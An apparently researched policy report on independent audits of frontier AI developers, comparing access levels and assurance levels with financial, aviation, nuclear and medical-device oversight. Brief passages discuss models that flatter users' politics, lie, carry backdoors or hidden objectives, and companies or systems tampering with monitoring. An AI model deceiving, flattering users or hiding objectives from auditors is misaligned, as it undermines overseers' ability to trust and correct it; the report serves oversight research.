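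Grey-box access can also include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Tern could then estimate how likely a harmful answer is without generating thousands of samples. This makes the results for a given prompt more precise, but Tern still has to think of the prompt.

### Weights and internal workings

With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use the results to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to try them. An auditor can also alter the model's internal state directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with prompts.

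Internal access also helps auditors test claims that a model lacks some property. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. Showing that the model's internal state contains no information about whether the user is liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence that it doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

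In one experiment, a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team limited to queries did not. White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, are still imperfect, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from open models, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried them on a closed model.

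### Documents, code, training records and staff

Even with complete access to a model, Tern could not tell from it whether Marlow ran the tests it reported, whether customers use the same version, or whether Marlow has a more dangerous model that it hasn't mentioned. To check claims about a company's conduct, an auditor needs to examine records and interview people.

Auditors can use training data to see which dangerous subjects a model may have learned about, and internal test results to find what the company hasn't tested. Interviews can reveal how staff make decisions that the written procedures describe badly or not at all. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check how the company uses its computing hardware, because unexplained use could indicate an undisclosed training run.

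Records alone can't establish how a model will behave next. The outside researchers who investigated the July attack worked at OpenAI's offices for six days but could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could study what the agents had done but not test whether the model would do it again.

### Can more queries make up for less access?

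Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied the depth of each probe's access to a model, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

In the first, Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of discrimination. They trained 1,650 small models for this task. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate better by collecting more outputs.

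The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Adding access to the raw score behind the prediction, and then to the model's internal layers, raised the average to roughly 0.7, which is still mediocre.

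The third task, detecting lies by four large open-weight language models, gave the most mixed results. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internal layers scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to one layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score rose to 0.98, and access to deeper layers added almost nothing. But the probes were trained on transcripts from models that had been instructed to lie. On other kinds of lie, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, and for some kinds more access made them worse.

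Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, and that companies and auditors can sometimes trade one for another. Charnock and colleagues argue that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, because even an auditor with all the training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries. The two positions are compatible if the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor measuring discrimination by a hiring tool can reasonably accept more queries in place of internal access, but one who suspects a hidden behaviour or a dishonest developer should not.

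The experiments do not show how many queries would be as useful as one layer of access in a bioweapons audit, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny and none of the tasks involved a dangerous capability.

### Access levels for model tests

The EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes the one before:

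- **AL1:** queries to several versions of the model, including versions without safeguards; visible reasoning; basic information about training data and internal tests; at least 20 business days.
- **AL2:** fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses to individual prompts, plus a detailed description of the company's own test methods.
- **AL3:** full access to the model's internal workings and filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports, and more than 20 business days.

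They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly achievable for developers today. They also read the Code as requiring at least AL1, though it allows other interpretations.

Time limits what an auditor can do with any level of access. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during testing.

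### AI Assurance Levels for whole companies

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give, and audits at the higher levels cover the whole company.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on or off; visible reasoning; some documents and key staff | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
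| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | Months at least | Conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered directly | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine anything | Several years | Conclusions are highly likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
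| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Conclusions should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1, Tern could report that in three weeks it had found no evidence that Marlow's model could reliably help with a bioweapon. At AAL-2, it could add that it had repeated a sample of Marlow's internal tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It would also check that the model it tested was the one Marlow's customers were using. Tern could largely rule out deliberate deception by Marlow only at AAL-4.

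Brundage and colleagues would make AAL-1 the minimum for all frontier AI, with the leading developers moving to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in secure access and standard methods. With significant investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both.

Their cost estimates are rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. AAL-2 looks like the more sensible minimum for a claim as serious as Marlow's. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and the audit is needed because outsiders can't rely on those statements.

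### Developers' security objections

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British security think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of risk. They include theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, accidental leaks, and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends.

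Theft of the weights would be the worst of these, but evaluators can also expose trade secrets without taking any files. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An auditor who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another. Some findings, such as a reliable way past Marlow's filter, would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could also use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

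Auditors and developers can reduce these risks in several ways:

- **Remote testing:** the developer runs the auditor's tools on its own servers and returns the results, so the weights never leave. The auditor can first develop the tests on a mock model.
- **On-site work:** auditors examine the most sensitive material in secure rooms or on monitored company devices, using temporary accounts that open only what they need.
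- **Staff separation:** a "clean team" sees the confidential material but stays out of work where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Different auditors can also examine different parts of the company.
- **Vetting and legal duties:** auditors undergo background checks or hold security clearances, sign confidentiality agreements, and face liability or professional sanctions if they break them.

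Companies already use similar measures when they share secrets with financial auditors or possible buyers. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its trade secrets than auditors are, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This is a fair reply to the worry about know-how, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that without outside legal rules, a company may have less control over visiting auditors than over its staff.

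Remote testing is difficult because some results let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights. The developer will therefore sometimes have good grounds to refuse a test, and someone has to settle the dispute. More advanced systems could keep the model secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

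Security measures can also weaken the audit, because a company that records everything an auditor does will see the test prompts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the audited company cannot observe. Someone still has to watch for theft, so a third party might have to keep the records.

Stein and colleagues think public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones, partly because their staff can hold security clearances. They would leave most black-box tests, and audits of governance and security, to private firms under public oversight. Fewer people would then see the most sensitive material, provided that governments can recruit staff who know how to examine it.

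### Access that only a law can guarantee

Anyone can query a product on sale or examine an open-weight model. For all other access, an auditor needs the developer's consent or a legal right. Developers do grant access, sometimes a great deal of it, but they can choose whom to admit and what to show. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that this power lets them favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less.

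Only a law can guarantee access to evidence that a developer would rather hide, such as a model used only inside the company, the records of tests that a model failed, or an interview with an engineer whom management has not authorised to speak. A law is also needed to guarantee that an auditor can return after a harsh report or inspect a site at short notice. Above all, an auditor who depends on consent cannot be sure of getting the records needed to check whether the company has left something out. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement for reasons like these.

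An auditor without legal powers can still draw adverse inferences when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do this, as existing auditing standards allow. Doing so puts pressure on a company that needs a favourable report to satisfy an insurer or a large customer, but a company that volunteered for the audit could cancel it.

Legal rights to evidence also differ in what they cover. The European Commission can demand a model's weights and test the model, while auditors in Illinois will have a right to the materials they need but no express right to run tests.

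## What does financial auditing show?

The United States has required companies that sell securities to the public to hire independent auditors since the 1930s. The auditors are private firms paid by the companies they audit, and for about 70 years the profession largely supervised itself. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress gave a public board the job of supervising auditors but let private firms keep doing the audits. AI policy borrows heavily from this system. Illinois's law relies on the system's auditing standards, and the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose is modelled on the public board.

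### Why Congress chose private auditors

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed two laws that require independent accountants to certify companies' financial statements. The Securities Act of 1933 covers companies that issue new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers companies whose securities trade on exchanges, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws.

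The bill before the Senate in 1933 would have given this work to government auditors. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, credits the switch to private auditors largely to one witness, Colonel Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of certified public accountants. Carter argued that private accountants already knew their clients' businesses and could audit them faster and more cheaply. He doubted that the government could recruit enough good accountants, and said it would have to put up more buildings in Washington for them. When Senator Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Carter also warned that government involvement would make the public trust the figures too much.

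Carter's profession stood to gain a great deal of work, and the senators barely tested his claims. Fritz writes in a history for the SEC Historical Society that the drafters considered government audits "at length", but the transcript Wiesen quotes suggests otherwise. The committee's chairman hurried Carter along after fewer than eight pages of testimony. The chief counsel of the agency that would first administer the law admitted he did not know what auditors did. Nobody dwelt on the fact that government auditors would not have depended on the companies for their fees. Congress hardly compared the two options before choosing private auditors in 1933, so its choice is weak evidence that they are better.

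The laws also changed the content of audit reports more than they changed whether companies hired auditors. Carter told the senators that 85 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examined decades of annual reports and found that most public companies had hired auditors before the law required it, and had chosen them partly for independence and competence.

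Congress also did not wait for settled auditing standards. In 1937, a member of the SEC recalled how hard it had been even to find a definition of "audit". Investigators then discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had faked about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had not checked the inventory in the warehouses or written to the customers. The profession had recommended both steps but required them only after the scandal.

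Congress rejected federal licensing and relied on an existing profession of about 15,000 certified public accountants, whom the states licensed with varying success. The Malackowskis gave Congress too much credit when they wrote in The Korea Times that it "decided who was qualified to look".

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, it had moved debts and losses into partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. Accounting rules at the time allowed this only if outside investors supplied at least 3 per cent of a partnership's capital, and at least one partnership fell short. Weeks before the bankruptcy, Enron corrected several years of accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The corrections erased almost $600 million of past profit.

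Andersen had strong reasons to keep Enron happy. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. A partner who refused to sign Enron's accounts would have put those fees at risk. The consulting made the conflict of interest worse, but the audit fees alone would have been a powerful motive.

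Andersen also had a large team working in Enron's offices, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee. Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal audit work, so its outside auditors were relying partly on their own colleagues' work. The partners who managed the Enron account could overrule colleagues who saw problems with Enron's accounting. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

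Nobody outside the profession was in a good position to intervene. The large firms reviewed one another's work every three years under a scheme run by their professional association. Reviewers knew that another large firm would soon be reviewing them, so they had a reason to be lenient. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report around the time of Enron's bankruptcy.

Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. AI has even fewer qualified auditors, so a regulator might be just as reluctant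 to ban a bad one.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which addressed most of the weaknesses at Andersen:

- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work, and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, which comes mainly from fees on listed companies and brokers.
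- An auditor may not also keep a client's books, design its financial systems or carry out its internal audits. It may still sell some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
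- An audit committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. Before the Act, executives often had the main say.
- Management must report every year on whether the company's internal controls over its financial reporting work. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on them.

The Act left some of the old incentives in place. The audited company still pays the auditor, and its directors still choose which firm to hire. Audit partners have to rotate but firms don't, so a firm can keep the same client for decades and has a continuing interest in its fees. Audit committees put some distance between the auditor and the executives whose figures it checks, but the committee members are themselves directors of the company.

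### What the inspections have found

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. By its own count, it has had more than 500 inspectors, who examine 220 to 230 firms a year. The inspectors review selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. By law, the board must publish a report on each inspection.

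The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The first four firms are the Big Four, which audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
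| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

An audit can count as faulty in these rates even when the company's accounts are accurate, because the auditor had too little evidence for them, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, so the average audit may be better than the table suggests. Still, 20 years after the Act, inspectors were faulting a quarter of the Big Four audits they inspected. The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms, where inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

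The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a combined Big Four rate of 14 to 17 per cent, not 8, and puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000.

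Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms see a draft report and have 30 days to challenge it before the board. In 2025, all four reports had the same date, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY. The board's chairman and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they recused themselves from EY's case.

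He admits that this is speculation, and his calculation can't show whether audits got better, inspections got softer, or inspectors chose different audits to inspect. Results at the two smaller firms also improved, by 26 percentage points at BDO and 15 at Grant Thornton, which fits any of these explanations. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't settle the question. Audit committees can ask their own auditors what changed between the draft and the final report.

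Two academic studies offer better evidence that inspections help, though they cover earlier years. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments did not allow it. Auditors whom the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once public oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Neither study shows that inspections prevent frauds as large as Enron's, which are too rare for this kind of comparison.

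### The board under pressure

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

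The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million and its chair's pay by 52 per cent (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*). The board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August, the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

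Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality-control system. Examining that system makes sense because a fault in it can affect hundreds of audits, but a firm can have good procedures and not follow them. At Andersen, the partners who managed the Enron account overruled one of the technical experts whose job was to catch bad accounting. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

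The PCAOB still has its legal powers, and in September 2026 a federal court rejected a challenge by two auditors the board was trying to discipline. But legislators who create a similar board for AI should notice how much the SEC could weaken the PCAOB without changing the law, by replacing its members and cutting its budget.

### Wirecard

Public supervision of auditors did not prevent a large failure in Germany. Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. EY's German firm had approved its accounts for about a decade.

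Wirecard claimed that trustees in Asia held the money in bank accounts. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not get confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of it, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Asking the bank is one of the most basic checks in auditing, similar to the check McKesson's auditors could have made in the 1930s by writing to its customers. By Wirecard's time, auditors had a settled procedure for this, but EY did not follow it properly.

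The government also discouraged outsiders who had noticed something wrong. After the Financial Times published allegations of fraud in 2019, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting that Wirecard's shares would fall and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In 2023, Germany's audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. Penalties can be small in the United States too. According to Scholl, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000.

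### Government examiners inside banks

American banks have private auditors, but government employees also examine the banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of resident examiners at the largest ones. They work there all year, reading internal reports, questioning managers, and checking loans and controls. The banks help to fund the OCC through compulsory fees but cannot choose or dismiss their examiners.

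Examiners can also tell a bank to fix a weakness, and the OCC can follow up with a formal order, a fine or limits on the bank's business. A financial auditor can refuse to approve the accounts or resign, but it can't order the company to do anything. However, investors can read the auditor's opinion, whereas examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, partly because a bad rating could cause a run on the bank. The public therefore has trouble judging whether examiners are doing their job.

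Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened perhaps 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reviewed its own supervision in 2017. It found that its lead examiner had met a senior Wells Fargo executive in January 2010 to discuss 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the targets. The review found no evidence that examiners had then investigated the causes or made the bank do so. The OCC did not fine Wells Fargo over these practices until 2016.

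The examiners had the access and legal powers that AI evaluators are asking for. They knew about the complaints years before the public did but failed to follow them up. Resident examiners may come to see problems as the bank's managers do, and few outsiders can challenge them because their work is confidential. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer could come to share its managers' views in the same way, though an evaluator that can publish its findings is easier to hold to account.

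### Where the comparison with AI fails

Financial auditors work with detailed rules about what counts as revenue, debt or cash. AI auditors have no comparable agreement on how much help with a pathogen is dangerous, and Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for working with outside assessors as "nascent". The 1930s suggest that legislators can require audits before every standard is ready. But accountants improved their standards after frauds like McKesson's, which cost investors money, while an AI failure that taught auditors as much could kill people.

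Financial auditors can also learn from a long record of past errors. When a company corrects its accounts or goes bankrupt, investigators can see what the auditor missed. AI auditors have little of this feedback. If Marlow's model went a year without helping anyone make a bioweapon, that would not show that Tern was right to approve its safeguards, since perhaps nobody capable had tried. A PCAOB for AI could check whether Tern had followed its own procedures, but it would have little evidence about which procedures catch dangerous models.

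Many financial claims are also easier to check than claims about AI systems. If Marlow claimed to have $2 billion in the bank, Tern could ask the bank, but no outside party can confirm what Marlow's filter will block. The difference is one of degree, because accounts also contain forecasts and judgments, as leading accountants told Congress in the 1930s. But annual accounts mostly describe a year that has ended, while Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

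Finally, investors want accurate accounts because they lose money when the accounts are wrong, which helps explain why most listed companies hired auditors before the law required it. Scholl argues that some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, because they would get a more useful product and would not bear all of the risk. A drug company, for example, might be pleased if Marlow's filter rarely interrupted its chemists. But most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have done business with Marlow or had any influence over its choice of auditor.

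## What do aviation, nuclear power and medical devices show?

Airline passengers, hospital patients and people who live near a reactor can die because of a bad audit, though they have no say in who carries it out. In this respect, these industries are a closer comparison for AI than financial auditing is. Governments divide audit powers differently in each industry. In American aviation, manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. In American nuclear power, government inspectors work inside the plants, and an industry body adds confidential reviews. In the EU, makers of medical devices choose and pay private firms to certify their products.

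### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Airlines cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the agency authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of employees who check the company's designs against the rules and approve them on the FAA's behalf.

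Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people in 2019, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they had to supervise Boeing's checks as well as carry out those the FAA kept for itself.

Most aviation authorities delegate some work, because manufacturers employ far more specialists than a regulator can. The review team thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. The case for delegation resembles the case for internal checks at AI developers, though a Boeing employee's approval could count as the government's.

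The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Another faulty reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 157 people.

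### How the FAA lost track of MCAS

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but few of its staff understood how Boeing had changed it. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing, the company extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents.

The paperwork made the change hard to see. The 737 dates from 1967, and the rules for modified aircraft required a fresh assessment only of the changed parts and the areas they affected. Many of the MAX documents therefore revised those for the previous model, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing briefed some FAA officials, but they worked in groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's unit.

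The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal papers, including that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds if MCAS misfired. This figure was based on FAA guidance for test pilots, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the guidance. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test and had no duty to do so.

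The officials who decided how much training pilots needed also lacked full information. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, so these officials could not properly assess whether pilots should learn about it.

At least one of the employees acting for the FAA saw the danger. In 2016, he asked colleagues at Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, both central to the crashes two years later. They dismissed some of his concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly, and he did not pass his concerns on to the FAA. Boeing's procedures discouraged him from doing so by requiring members of the unit to try to settle problems internally first. They could contact FAA engineers only about technical points, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The review team also found signs that managers had put undue pressure on members of the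 unit.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but more government engineers would not have helped if their managers had ignored them, and the House committee's staff documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

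### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The main changes affect who acts for the agency and what they must tell it:

- The FAA approves the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf and can remove them. It may not delegate work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until it has verified the assumptions about how people will respond, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell.
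- FAA safety advisers keep in touch with these employees throughout certification, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports.
- Manufacturers may not pressure these employees or give them other work that interferes with their duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

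The last change matters most for a test like the ten-second one, because approving the right employees achieves little if their employer can withhold a bad result. But the manufacturer still pays these employees and makes decisions about their careers. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for retaliation against them.

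Government tests can also go wrong when the company helps run them. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Government inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's commercial reactors and usually stations at least two resident inspectors at each site. They watch control-room work, check repairs and follow up on faults. Specialist teams also visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. NRC rules entitle resident inspectors to access equivalent to that of regular employees and forbid the operator from warning its staff that an inspector is coming. AI companies have promised some evaluators similar access, but a nuclear operator cannot withdraw the inspectors' access after a bad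 report.

The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, apart from those on security, and can fine an operator or order it to shut down a reactor. Operators pay for most of the agency's budget of about $1 billion a year through compulsory fees, but they do not choose their inspectors. The NRC also moves resident inspectors to another site after several years so they do not grow too close to the staff they inspect.

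The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a site. The team compares the plant with the best in the industry, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly enforces the legal minimum. INPO gives the operator's chief executive a confidential grade. A poor grade can embarrass the executive among their peers and raise the plant's insurance premiums.

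INPO and the NRC divide some of the work. For example, the NRC accepts training programmes that INPO has accredited, and its staff can see some of INPO's findings. Confidentiality makes it easier for plant workers to admit mistakes to visitors who do the same job, but it also means the public knows less. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, partly because INPO might otherwise stop supplying them.

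Two layers of inspection still missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001, NRC staff feared cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The operator objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of the lid's steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure water.

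The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to limit the operator's financial losses. Resident inspectors had been on site for years and INPO had reviewed the plant, but neither had recognised how far the corrosion had gone. The NRC had the powers it needed to find the damage and close the reactor sooner, but it gave too much weight to the cost of closing. A regulator with the power to hold back an AI model worth billions of dollars would face the same temptation.

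### PIP and the certifier that never tested an implant

European law leaves much of the checking of medical devices to "notified bodies", private organisations that national authorities designate. The manufacturer of a higher-risk device must hire one of them and get its certificate before selling the device in the EU.

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its files. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

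TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. In those ten years, TÜV Rheinland did not inspect the company's business records or have an implant tested. Its auditors could have seen from purchase records that PIP was buying far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too.

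Its defence had some support in the law. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but that they had to take all the steps needed to check a device if they had evidence that it might not comply. This rule is weak because a certifier that does few checks will seldom find evidence that obliges it to investigate.

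The court left it to each country to decide when a patient could claim damages from a certifier. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but ruled in another PIP case in 2020 that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Patients may get compensation more than a decade after their operations, but the prospect of such a judgment did little to protect them at the time.

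### Stricter certifiers and longer queues

The EU adopted new rules for medical devices in 2017, and they took full effect in 2021. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help to assess each certifier, known as a notified body, before its national authority designates it. Under the old rules, a weak national authority could approve a weak certifier whose certificates were valid across the EU.

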